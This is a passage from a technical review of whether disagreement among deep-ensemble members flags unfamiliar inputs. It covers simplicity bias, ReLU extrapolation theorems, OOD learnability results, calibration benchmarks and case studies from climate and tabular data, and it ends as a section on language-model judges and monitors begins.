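*Diversifying Deep Ensembles* (Dereka, Karpukhin and colleagues, 2023) compared the saliency maps of independently trained image classifiers on four datasets. A saliency map marks the regions of an image that most affect a prediction. When the maps of an ensemble's members were more alike, more members usually agreed with the ensemble's prediction. This is only a correlation, and easy images might cause both the similarity and the agreement, but it is consistent with the idea that members agree because they rely on the same parts of the image.

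They also measured the correlation between the members' errors on test images, which was 0.59 on CIFAR-10, 0.63 on the similar but harder CIFAR-100, and 0.94 on ImageNet. Combining five networks on ImageNet reduced the error only from 25.4% to 24.8%, a much smaller gain than Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had reported. The ImageNet networks trained for only 30 passes through the data, at a hundredth of the learning rate used for the other datasets. This suggests that these networks all started from the same pretrained network, which would make them more alike than the members of a true deep ensemble. Developers who build ensembles by fine-tuning a single pretrained model may see similarly correlated errors and small gains.

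### A preference for simple features

Even when several solutions fit the training data, training may pick the same one every time. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) used purpose-built datasets to study simplicity bias, the tendency of ordinary training to find simple models. One dataset had 50 features, each sufficient to classify every example correctly. A single cut along the simplest feature separated the two classes. Each of the other 49 features arranged the classes in five alternating bands, which took four cuts to separate.

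Shah and colleagues randomised some of the features to find out which ones the networks used. Randomising the simplest feature reduced accuracy to chance. Randomising all the others at once left the predictions unchanged and had no noticeable effect on the raw scores behind them. The result was the same with 249 complex features and one simple one. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy on them once the simple feature was removed. For a small ReLU network on a simplified version of the data, there is also a proof that training relies on the simple feature.

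A second test used images made of a handwritten digit stacked on a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using the digit alone, although one of the four designs could classify the photographs without the digits with 95.4% accuracy.

A zero stacked on a truck never occurs in training. Since the photograph has almost no effect on the raw scores, each network gives this image nearly the same confident prediction as it gives a zero on a car. An ensemble of such networks would agree on the truck image just as closely as on the car image, so disagreement would not flag it.

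Shah and colleagues trained ensembles of independent networks on their constructed data, but the ensembles used none of the complex features. Where the simplest feature was noisy, ensembles of 3, 5 and 10 networks all stayed at 75% accuracy, even though the complex features could have given 100%. Using different kinds of network might not help either. Essentially the same small change to the input caused errors in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, because they all relied on the same simple feature.

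Ensembles did better when the data contained several equally simple features, because members could rely on different ones and pooling their predictions helped. Disagreement may therefore flag an unfamiliar input that breaks the link between features that are about equally easy to learn. If one feature is much easier to learn than the rest, all the members are likely to rely on it.

These datasets are artificial, and natural images rarely have one perfectly predictive shortcut. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder case in real medical images. The team imaged the same slices of prostate tissue with an infrared microscope, which records ten wavelengths, and in ordinary colour after staining with the standard dye. Networks trained to spot tumours were right 83.9% of the time on the stained images but only 76.4% on the infrared ones.

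The infrared images did contain the information, since networks trained on artificial stained images that Oh and colleagues generated from them reached 83.2% accuracy. But the networks trained on the infrared images themselves had learned the tissue's overall spectrum and little about its shapes. Reducing each infrared image to one uniform spectrum and retraining changed their accuracy by less than half a percentage point, while the same treatment lowered the accuracy of the stained-image networks by more than 20 points. Oh and colleagues attribute this to the spectrum alone fitting 82.6% of the training examples, which leaves little pressure to learn anything harder.

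Eleven methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty all worked less well on the infrared networks than on the stained-image networks. Each method uses a single network, so this result doesn't measure ensemble disagreement. Infrared networks trained on different groups of patients had less similar internal values than stained-image networks did, which suggests that some disagreement might remain. Even if the networks all overlook shape, they can differ in how they use the spectrum.

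### Features the task never required

Simplicity bias makes networks neglect features that would have helped in training. Training also doesn't push networks to learn features that are useless for the training task. For example, a network can learn to tell cats from trucks without learning the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to classify CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then tested it on images of dogs. Its features for dogs (the values in its last hidden layer) overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats. They scored each image by Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the nearest class's average features, adjusted for how widely the features normally spread in each direction. The AUROC for telling dogs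 from the three familiar classes was 0.537, barely better than chance.

This experiment measured feature distance in one network. The result is relevant to disagreement because the network computes its class probabilities from these features. If a dog and a cat have the same features in every member of an ensemble, each member must give them the same probabilities, so all the members will confidently classify the dog as a cat. But the overlap was not perfect, and separately trained networks might confuse dogs with cats to different degrees. The AUROC of a disagreement score could therefore be higher than 0.537, but this experiment did not measure how much higher.

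Li and colleagues also asked how well any detector could do with a network's features. For each of four networks trained on ImageNet, they trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ImageNet images from those of OOD images. They call this classifier an oracle because it learns from OOD examples that a real detector would not have. It still could not fully separate the two on harder datasets, and they treat its remaining error (1 minus its AUROC) as irreducible. This error fell only slowly as models got bigger. The largest model they tried, pretrained on internet-scale data, still had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet's standard 1,000.

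"Irreducible" is a little strong, since a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one can't. The oracle also worked with one network at a time, and pooling the features from all the networks in an ensemble might reveal more.

Much of the error on these datasets arose instead because the detector couldn't identify which features were useful, even though they were present. When Li and colleagues used OOD examples to pick the most informative combinations of features, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the combinations that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on photographs of textures and of plants and animals. Developers who don't know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect can't pick the right combinations in advance.

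### Extrapolation far from the data

An input can also be unfamiliar because its values are extreme, such as a laboratory result entered in the wrong unit. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks assign almost full confidence to their predictions on such inputs.

The proof relies on the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within a region, the raw score for class k is a linear function, v_k·x + a_k. When an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From then on, the score for class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, so the gaps between the classes' scores grow linearly with α, and the leading class's probability approaches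 1. With two classes, a gap of 5 gives the leading class a probability of 99.3%, and a gap of 10 gives it 99.995%.

The theorem covers almost every direction in which an input can grow, under the weak condition that no two classes have the same v_k in a region. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded.

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extended this work to ensembles. It proved that when one feature of an input grows without limit, the variance, total entropy and mutual information of the members' predictions all approach fixed values. The proof assumes that, far from the data, every class score in every member still changes with every feature. These measures therefore don't keep rising with distance from the data, as a score for detecting OOD inputs ideally would.

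A fixed score can still be high. If all five members become certain of eczema, the mutual information settles at zero and the flag misses the input. If four become certain of eczema and one of psoriasis, it settles at 0.72 bits, which would exceed many thresholds. The theorem doesn't determine which happens. In Ulmer and Cinà's two-dimensional demonstration, an ordinary ensemble had large open areas of constant uncertainty, and these were less pronounced in an ensemble whose training encouraged the members to differ.

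Networks seem to behave differently on more realistic data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on eight image and text datasets and found that predictions usually moved towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the best guess possible without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the frequency of each class in the training set. They traced the effect to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals, so the network's fixed bias terms dominated its output.

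This behaviour is cautious, but it is bad for a disagreement flag. All the members trained on the same labels, so they should all drift towards the same class frequencies. If three classes made up 50%, 30% and 20% of the training set, every member would give those probabilities. A threshold on total entropy, which would be 1.49 bits, could catch the input, but a threshold on disagreement could not, because the mutual information would be zero. Kang and colleagues did not measure disagreement, so this is a prediction from their result. They also found exceptions, such as adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to cause mistakes.

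### Choosing a label and recognising the training distribution

Li and colleagues argue that these failures all arise because training teaches a classifier to choose between its labels, not to judge whether an input belongs to the training distribution. A classifier for cats and dogs can confidently call an airplane a cat if the airplane has the features that separate cats from dogs. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x is OOD depends on the ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x), where p(x) is the density of familiar data. Training on familiar data alone provides no information about the numerator.

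If this is right, confidence scores should sometimes be low for familiar inputs and high for unfamiliar ones. The first happens in ImageNet, where many photographs contain objects from several classes, and the AUROC for telling these from photographs of new classes was only about 0.6. To test the second, Li and colleagues ran 14 models on three OOD datasets, using the highest class probability as the score. A threshold that passed 95% of ordinary images also passed 66.5% of the OOD images on average.

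They found the same in text. A language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another was 96.3% accurate on varied writing. When they tested it on sentence pairs based on image captions, a threshold that passed 95% of familiar pairs also passed 95% to 96% of the new ones, depending on the score. An uninformative score would also pass about 95% of the new pairs.

All of these figures come from the confidence of single models. A disagreement score should work better on the photographs that show several objects, but not on confident mistakes that every member of the ensemble makes.

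Li and colleagues make a separate argument about ensembles. Epistemic uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate. With unlimited familiar data, the posterior would collapse onto a single model, and mutual information would be zero for every input, including unfamiliar ones. Mutual information therefore can't measure unfamiliarity.

To demonstrate this, they took a network trained on ImageNet, kept its features fixed, and trained only a new final layer to tell airplanes, dogs and trucks apart. They approximated the posterior over that layer's weights with a normal distribution. As they added training data, the posterior narrowed and OOD detection got worse, until it was close to that of a single model. They plot this result but give no numbers in the text, and they did not train a deep ensemble.

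A rough calculation shows why a final layer behaves this way. Suppose the uncertainty about one weight is 1/√n after n training examples. If the feature it multiplies has a value of 10 on some OOD input, the raw score for that input has a spread of 10/√n, which is 1 after 100 examples and 0.1 after 10,000.

A whole network can vary in more ways than its final layer alone. Some of its ReLUs may output zero for every familiar input. The weights leading out of such a unit have no effect on the training error, so familiar data can't determine them, but they do affect the network's output on an unfamiliar input that switches the unit on. Unless the penalty on large weights shrinks them to near zero, these weights can keep the members different however much familiar data there is.

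The experiments by Fellaji and Pennerath described earlier partly support each side. With many training examples, disagreement among small networks failed to detect house numbers, as the argument from posterior collapse predicts, but disagreement among large networks detected them well. Li and colleagues' argument therefore shows that disagreement can disappear as data accumulate, but not that this happens in the large networks people normally use.

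### Where detection works anyway

Detectors built on classifiers are still useful on many benchmarks. Dereka and colleagues tested ordinary deep ensembles of five models on OpenOOD's datasets and got the following AUROCs.

| Training data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.925 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.911 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.826 | 0.806 |
| ImageNet | 0.750 | 0.827 |

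The detectors would catch a large share of unfamiliar inputs on digits and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they score a randomly chosen near-OOD image as less unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one about a quarter of the time. Dereka and colleagues computed these scores from the members' averaged outputs, so the table suggests that ensembles can detect new classes but doesn't show that disagreement between members is what helps.

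Larger and better-trained models also do better. When Li and colleagues tested the highest class probability as a flag, a small network missed 83% of the images in ImageNet-OOD and 71% of the texture photographs, while the largest model missed 56% and 48%. This is a real improvement, but the largest model still missed too many images to be much of a safeguard on its own.

The benchmarks in the table all involve new classes, so none tests covariate shift alone. Li and colleagues point out that designers try to keep a classifier's predictions the same under such shifts. For instance, a convolutional network is built to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. Agreement among the members on a familiar object in an unfamiliar setting may therefore reflect good design. The danger is that the same shift may instead have misled all of them, and their agreement doesn't show which has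 happened.

### What the learnability theorems prove

The obstacles described so far are specific to particular networks and training methods. Theorists have also asked whether any method could learn to detect OOD inputs from in-distribution examples alone. In the setting that Zhen Fang and others formalised in 2022, training inputs come from a distribution D_in. At test time, an input comes from D_in with probability 1 − α and from an unseen distribution D_out with probability α. The learner knows which pairs of D_in and D_out are possible, but not which pair the inputs come from.

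Detection is learnable if a learner with enough familiar examples can get as close as desired to the lowest possible error rate, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. It is uniformly learnable if the same number of examples is enough for every possible pair, and non-uniformly learnable if the number needed can depend on the pair.

When D_in and D_out overlap, perfect detection is impossible because the same input could have come from either. The 2022 paper proved that even when they never overlap, detection is not uniformly learnable, without further assumptions, by any class of detectors of limited complexity (formally, of finite VC dimension). *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) gives a condition that any learnable case must satisfy and uses it to prove several impossibility theorems. It also notes that some of the theorems' conditions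 may not hold in practice.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result and disproved a conjecture from the 2022 paper. They showed that the lack of overlap does not guarantee even non-uniform learnability, however complex the detectors can be. This is because any finite sample fits too many possibilities. If the training examples are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, then 0.5 might be an ordinary value that hasn't come up yet, or one that only D_out produces.

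They then asked which extra assumptions make detection possible. The table gives their results for inputs that are lists of real numbers. "Bounded" means there is a known limit on how far apart two familiar inputs can be.

| Assumption about D_in and D_out | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | No | No |
| They are more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if D_in is bounded |
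| They do not overlap, and the density of one of them changes smoothly enough | Yes | Yes, if D_in is bounded |
| They do not overlap, and D_in fills a convex region | Not with two or more numbers per input | Not with two or more numbers per input |
| As in the row above, and D_in has a density | Yes | No, even if D_in is bounded |

The paper's main method accepts an input only if it could not be OOD under any pair of distributions that fits the training examples. When the two distributions are more than τ apart, this means accepting inputs within τ of some training example and rejecting everything else. The method's guarantees do not carry over to a disagreement flag, because the flag does not directly measure distance from the data and ensemble members can agree at any distance.

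The rule can also require enormous amounts of data. Suppose familiar inputs fill a cube with sides of length 1, and τ is 0.1. One way to guarantee that the rule accepts familiar inputs is to divide the cube into cells measuring less than τ from corner to corner and collect an example from each. This takes about 10 examples if each input is one number, about 200 if it is two numbers, and about 10^15 if it is ten. Photographs contain thousands of numbers, although they occupy only a small part of the space of possible images.

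The impossibility theorems concern the worst case among all the pairs an assumption allows, so detectors can still do well on particular datasets. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because benchmark data happen to have helpful properties, such as a clear separation between familiar and unfamiliar images. A developer who relies on a benchmark score is assuming that the inputs in deployment will have those properties too.

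## What tests on shifted data show

Researchers test ensembles on shifted data in two main ways. Some corrupt familiar inputs and check whether the ensemble's confidence still matches its accuracy. Others use inputs from a different source and check whether the disagreement score flags them. Ensembles have done better on the first kind of test than on the second.

### Calibration under increasing corruption

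Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison of the first kind in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained classifiers on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, ImageNet, newsgroup posts and 37 million online advert records, then moved the test data steadily away from the training data. They rotated the digits or slid them sideways, and corrupted the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. In the advert records, they replaced a growing share of the category values with random ones.

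Calibration in the table is measured by the expected calibration error. To calculate it, predictions are grouped into bins by confidence, and the gaps between average confidence and accuracy in each bin are averaged, with fuller bins counting more. An error of 0.11 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 11 percentage points on average. The table gives the median error over the corrupted versions of each dataset, and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

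| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Dropout in the last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Bayesian network | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
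| Bayesian last layer only | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the corruption grew. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by a constant, chosen on held-back familiar data so that confidence matches accuracy. It worked well on familiar and lightly corrupted images, but the constant was wrong for heavily corrupted ones. The ensemble held up best, and five members were enough for most of its advantage. A single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated than the original.

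The adverts were an exception. The ensemble's median calibration error there was 0.100, about the same as a single network's 0.097, while Monte Carlo dropout's was lower, at 0.085. Temperature scaling had an error of 0.113, worse than the uncorrected single network.

Ovadia and colleagues also tried inputs with no correct label. When trained on digits, most of the methods stayed highly confident about images of letters. In the newsgroup test, only ensembles had consistently higher entropy on posts from unfamiliar topics than on posts from familiar ones.

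All these figures describe the averaged prediction, because Ovadia and colleagues did not score disagreement separately. Some disagreement must contribute to the good calibration, since averaging lowers confidence only where members differ, but this does not show whether disagreement would identify individual corrupted images.

### Calibration and missed inputs

An ensemble can be perfectly calibrated and still fail to flag any unfamiliar input. Suppose it gives 90% confidence to each of 1,000 images and correctly classifies all 800 familiar ones but only 100 of the 200 unfamiliar ones. Its accuracy is 90%, the same as its confidence, so its calibration error is zero. But all 100 mistakes are on unfamiliar images, and its confidence can't be used to identify those images because it is the same for all 1,000.

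An ensemble can also detect unfamiliar inputs well while being poorly calibrated on them, because detection depends on the order of the confidence scores rather than their exact values. If an ensemble gives 99% confidence to every familiar image and 95% to every unfamiliar one, a threshold of 97% separates them perfectly. But if it is right on only half of the unfamiliar images, its confidence on them is 45 percentage points too high.

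In *probly*, a November 2026 benchmark of 23 methods, Hofman, Damke and colleagues found that one ensemble's total uncertainty was useful even though its disagreement was not. The method, SubEnsemble, takes less compute than a standard ensemble, and its members rarely disagree. On CIFAR-10, its total uncertainty picked out its mistakes about as well as a single network's did. When it could abstain on its least certain images, its average accuracy over all abstention rates was 0.994, against 0.993 for the single network. But its disagreement score detected new classes no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.502.

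Calibration is different from detection, but poor calibration makes missed inputs more harmful. If a system acts whenever its confidence is at least 90%, and it is calibrated on the inputs it receives, at most a tenth of its actions rest on a wrong answer. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, then tested them on DNA from those classes mixed with DNA from 60 others. Even with the best method, an ensemble, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were correct, so such a system would have acted on a wrong answer more than a third of the time.

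When ensemble members make the same mistake, the averaged prediction can stay overconfident and a disagreement flag misses the input. If five members each give 95% to a different skin condition, the average gives each of those conditions only about 20%. If all five wrongly give 95% to eczema, the average is still 95%. Averaging therefore reduces overconfidence only when the members disagree. Temperature scaling can lower the confidence, but it divides all the members' scores by the same constant, so identical predictions stay identical and the measured disagreement stays at zero.

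### What disagreement adds to single-model uncertainty

Disagreement tends to rise on shifted data. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked whether the rise contains any information that the members' own uncertainty lacks. They built ten ensembles for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet, each with five networks. The shifted data had the same classes as the training data and consisted of new photographs that other researchers had collected by the original procedure, shrunken ImageNet pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes, and artificially corrupted images.

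Disagreement was measured as the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. A single model's uncertainty was 1 − Σ p(y)², which is 0 when one class has all the probability. The ensemble's total uncertainty, calculated with the same formula from the members' averaged probabilities, equals the disagreement plus the members' average uncertainty.

Variance was higher on the shifted images, as earlier papers had found. But the difference almost vanished when Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted images for which the members' average uncertainty was the same. The remaining difference was about 1% in their main examples, and a few per cent or statistically insignificant for most other pairs of ensemble and dataset.

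A simplified example shows how both findings can hold. Suppose disagreement averages 0.01 on images that are easy for the ensemble's members and 0.10 on images that are hard for them, whether the images are familiar or shifted. If 10% of familiar images are hard, average disagreement on them is 0.019. If 40% of shifted images are hard, it is 0.046. Disagreement more than doubles only because more of the images are hard, which a single model's uncertainty would also have revealed.

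One exception was on CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest random noise, where an ensemble's variance was considerably higher than expected from its members' uncertainty. Such exceptions followed no clear pattern across networks and corruptions, so a developer could not have relied on them.

A Gaussian process passed the same test. Abe and colleagues fitted one to 25 points between 0 and 5, and its predictions had a much larger spread between −5 and 0 than between 0 and 5, even when the points compared had equal noise. The failure is therefore specific to ensembles of neural networks rather than a general feature of uncertainty estimates.

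They also give an equation that explains what variance measures. Let y be the correct answer, written as a list with a 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. For any input,

(1/M) Σ_m ‖p_m − y‖² = ‖p̄ − y‖² + (1/M) Σ_m ‖p_m − p̄‖².

The left side is the members' average squared error, known as the Brier score. The right side is the ensemble's own error plus the disagreement. Disagreement is therefore the amount of error that averaging removes, and it does not directly measure the error that remains. If two members give the right class 0.9 and 0.1, their average error is 0.82, made up of 0.32 from disagreement and 0.50 from the ensemble's own error. If both give it 0.01, their average error is 1.96 and disagreement is zero.

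Abe and colleagues found that one large network removed much the same errors as an ensemble of four small networks with nearly equal performance. The two models' improvements over a single small network on each image had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar data and 0.76 on shifted data. This seems to conflict with the finding that doubling the filters did not improve calibration. One possible reason is that Abe and colleagues chose large networks that matched the ensemble on familiar data, while doubling the filters may not have achieved that. They also found that an ensemble performed about as well on shifted data as would be expected of a single model with the same performance on familiar data.

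These results cover only shifts that keep the same classes. For those shifts, they are strong evidence that disagreement mostly duplicates information a developer could get from single models.

### New classes at ImageNet scale

To test new classes, Xia and Bouganis trained five standard image networks (ResNet-50s) on 200 of ImageNet's classes and tested them on nine sets of OOD images. These ranged from closely related ImageNet classes to plants and animals, textures, frames from colonoscopy videos and pure noise. The table gives the FPR@95 of several scores as percentages, and lower is better.

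| Score | Mean over nine datasets | Plants and animals (iNaturalist) |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 78.84 | 90.05 |
| Entropy of a single network | 62.12 | 59.22 |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 57.97 | 57.19 |
| Average entropy of the members | 57.48 | 52.31 |
| Energy of a single network | 47.71 | 46.18 |
| Average energy of the members | 43.38 | 40.14 |

Xia and Bouganis's figures are probably rates of missed inputs, but they could be rates of false alarms, because Xia and Bouganis never state which class is positive. Fang and colleagues, who tested several of the same scores, follow the usual convention of setting the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass. For the highest class probability on iNaturalist, Xia and Bouganis report 60.8%, which is similar to the 56% to 61% for five networks that Fang and colleagues trained. This similarity is only weak support, because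 those networks had a different design and learned 1,000 classes.

On that reading, a flag that wrongly stops 5% of familiar images misses about 79% of unfamiliar ones if it uses mutual information, 62% if it uses one network's entropy, and 43% if it uses the members' average energy. On iNaturalist, mutual information misses nine images in ten. On the other reading, a flag that catches 95% of unfamiliar images would also stop 79%, 62% or 43% of familiar ones, respectively. Mutual information performs worst either way, and a single network scored by energy performs better than five networks scored by disagreement.

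Averaging the entropies of five ensemble members still detected shifted inputs better than one network's entropy did, even though the average doesn't measure disagreement. Xia and Bouganis explain this by treating each network as a separate detector. The detectors make mistakes on different images, so averaging their scores cancels some of the mistakes. An ensemble can therefore be good at detection even when disagreement between its members is a poor flag.

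The exception was ImageNet-O, the set of images that a trained network labels confidently. On this set, a single network's entropy had an FPR@95 of about 80%, and mutual information did best. Xia and Bouganis attribute this to confident members being able to disagree more. They did not test that explanation separately, but they point to a similar result in machine translation, where disagreement was useful for detecting when models confidently copied an unfamiliar sentence instead of translating it.

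Results like these can depend on chance in training. Fang and colleagues found that, with one detection method, the FPR@95 of five networks with the same design ranged from 46.6% to 84.7%. The scores that Xia and Bouganis used varied much less between networks on most datasets. A gap of about 30 points on iNaturalist is too large to attribute to that variation, although Xia and Bouganis tested only one ensemble.

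Later results are kinder to disagreement. Hofman and colleagues scored deep ensembles by mutual information and got these AUROCs.

| Training data and test | Single network | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 0.872 | 0.901 |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 0.912 | 0.928 |
| ImageNet, near-OOD | 0.777 | 0.783 |
| ImageNet, far-OOD | 0.779 | 0.820 |

On iNaturalist alone, mutual information scored 0.815, almost the same as the 0.820 that Xia and Bouganis found. The baselines differed much more. A single network's entropy scored 0.896 on iNaturalist for Xia and Bouganis, while the single network of Hofman and colleagues averaged 0.779 over iNaturalist and textures. The number of classes and the training also differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that disagreement was measured against a weaker baseline in 2026 and had not become a better flag since 2022. Temperature scaling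 raised the single network's near-OOD score on ImageNet to 0.788, slightly above the ensemble's.

The formula for disagreement also matters. Hofman and colleagues tried a score based on the members' votes, which is zero whenever they all favour the same class. The deep ensemble's AUROC for telling CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images fell from 0.901 with mutual information to 0.799 with this score. Variance scored 0.893, but it trailed mutual information by more on ImageNet. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) also found mutual information the best of three disagreement scores with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, but warns that this result can depend on the shift.

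The voting result also limits how often the members can have falsely agreed. An image with a unanimous vote scores zero, so at best it ties with a familiar image. An AUROC of 0.799 was therefore possible only if the members split on about 60% or more of the CIFAR-100 images. On the harder of the two near-OOD sets for ImageNet, the AUROC was 0.663, which guarantees a split on only about a third of the images.

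### Tests in which disagreement tracked the shift

The strongest favourable result comes from climate prediction. El Niño is a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, and La Niña is the corresponding cooling. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, McAfee and Barnes (2025) trained networks to use three months of sea-surface temperature, ocean heat and wind data to predict which of four phases the Pacific would be in for each of the next 24 months. All the data came from simulations of 1850 to 2100 under a scenario of continued warming, with separate simulations for training and testing.

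Researchers trained three ensembles of 100 networks each, one on data up to 1949, one up to 2024 and one up to 2098. In the simulated future, the members' errors grew, and disagreement began to rise with them around 2040. Both rose more in the two ensembles that had no training data from the late 21st century, so disagreement behaved here as a measure of unfamiliarity should.

For predictions more than about ten months ahead, the members' own uncertainty, measured by their average entropy, fell slightly as their errors grew, but their disagreement rose. This is good evidence that disagreement can add information on some tasks. The result differs from the pattern that Abe and colleagues found in images, where disagreement followed the members' uncertainty.

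McAfee and Barnes also report that accuracy fell most when a prediction started from La Niña conditions, but disagreement rose by similar amounts for all four phases. At some lead times, a smaller rise in disagreement came with a larger rise in error. This fits the equation above, in which disagreement measures how much averaging helps. McAfee and Barnes add that disagreement cannot reveal a change in how the future depends on the inputs if the inputs look the same.

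The ensembles were poorly calibrated at short lead times even on familiar data, although their members were well calibrated. Averaging made each ensemble more accurate than any of its members. But an averaged prediction has at least as much entropy as its members have on average, so the ensemble's confidence could not rise to match its accuracy. Temperature scaling largely corrected this. Despite the poor calibration, disagreement among the members still signalled the shift in this case.

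Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) got mixed results on tabular data in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*. BatchEnsemble needs fewer computing resources than an ordinary deep ensemble because its members share most of their weights and differ only in small sets of numbers that rescale each layer's inputs and outputs. They compared the two methods, using ten members in each. To create a shift, they found the two most influential numerical features in each dataset and moved every example in the top or bottom 2.5% of either one from the training data to the test set.

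The table gives average disagreement before and after the shift. The first two rows are variances and the others are mutual information, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

| Dataset | BatchEnsemble | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.001 → 0.073 | 0.001 → 0.386 |
| Diabetes progression | 0.001 → 0.001 | 0.000 → 0.001 |
| Breast cancer | 0.016 → 0.015 | 0.007 → 0.009 |
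| Income above $50,000 | 0.007 → 0.009 | 0.027 → 0.031 |
| Vowel sounds | 0.009 → 0.026 | 0.007 → 0.017 |

Disagreement rose enormously on the house-price dataset but hardly at all on the two medical datasets. These averages understate any rise on the unfamiliar examples, because the test set also includes ordinary ones. The test set is 20% of the data, but if the two features are independent, only about 10% of all examples (1 − 0.95²) are extreme in at least one of them, so about half the test set is ordinary.

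Disagreement did not rise on the shifted breast cancer data, but a flag that missed those patients might have done no harm, because Blørstad and colleagues describe predictive performance as unchanged by the shift. On house prices, however, the typical error of both kinds of ensemble rose from about 0.10 to 0.18, with prices scaled from 0 to 1.

The house-price test also shows that calibration and detection are different properties. After the shift, the deep ensemble's total variance was 0.417, about 13 times its squared error. The single network had the best calibration scores, but its typical error was 0.54, three times the ensemble's. A developer who chose by calibration alone would have picked the single network, which performed worst after the shift and produced no disagreement score.

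*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports how well a five-member ensemble trained on intensive-care patients' records detected records of newborns. Mutual information had an AUROC of 0.752, against 0.701 for a score based on the highest class probability. This modest improvement comes from one trained ensemble, so its size is uncertain. Average mutual information was 2.3 times as high for newborns as for familiar patients. Yet if one patient were drawn at random from each group, the newborn would have lower mutual information about a quarter of the time.

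### What may separate the successes from the failures

The contrast arises partly because McAfee and Barnes, and Blørstad and colleagues, report average disagreement over many inputs, while an AUROC compares the scores of individual inputs. If scores follow a bell curve and unfamiliar inputs score half a standard deviation higher on average, the AUROC for single inputs is only 0.64. Averaging the scores of 100 independent inputs from the same source makes the gap five standard deviations of the average and raises the AUROC above 0.999. Disagreement can therefore help detect a gradual change in a whole stream of data even when it is poor at flagging a single unusual patient.

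Other explanations are conjectures, because no experiment here varied one feature of the task while holding the rest fixed. The kind of output may matter. House-price networks can predict any number, so their predictions can spread apart without limit beyond the training range, whereas a classifier's probabilities have to add up to one. This can't be the whole explanation, because the diabetes networks also predict a number and their disagreement did not change. Perhaps the relationship they learned from 442 patients was simple enough that every network extended it in the same way.

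Another possible explanation is the confidence of the individual members. Disagreement did best on ImageNet-O, where the members were probably confident, and it outperformed the members' own uncertainty on long-range El Niño predictions, where the members grew more confident as their predictions got worse. If this is the reason, disagreement is most useful when a single model's confidence is misleading. Even then, it can miss inputs on which the members rely on the same shortcut, because they will be both confident and unanimous.

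The type of shift probably matters too. Climate change altered the variability of temperature, heat and wind over large parts of the ocean, so ensemble members that relied on different regions or variables may have made different errors. A new plant species may lack the features of any known class, so that every member makes a low-confidence prediction. These shifts all came from outside the system, and shifts caused by a system's own choices are a harder case.

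*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which evaluates networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that ensemble disagreement does not explicitly compare new inputs with the training inputs. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether the members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. The result for one kind of shift may not hold for another. In tests by Xia and Bouganis, mutual information computed from the same five networks was the best of the scores compared on ImageNet-O and the worst on iNaturalist.

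## Language models that agree and are wrong

The networks in the ensembles described so far share a design and a training set. Developers who work with language models often build more varied ensembles by putting the same question to models from several companies, or by having one model check another's output. Researchers call the checking model a judge if it grades answers, and a monitor if it watches a deployed system for unsafe behaviour. When the models disagree, the system can send the case to a person or a stronger model.

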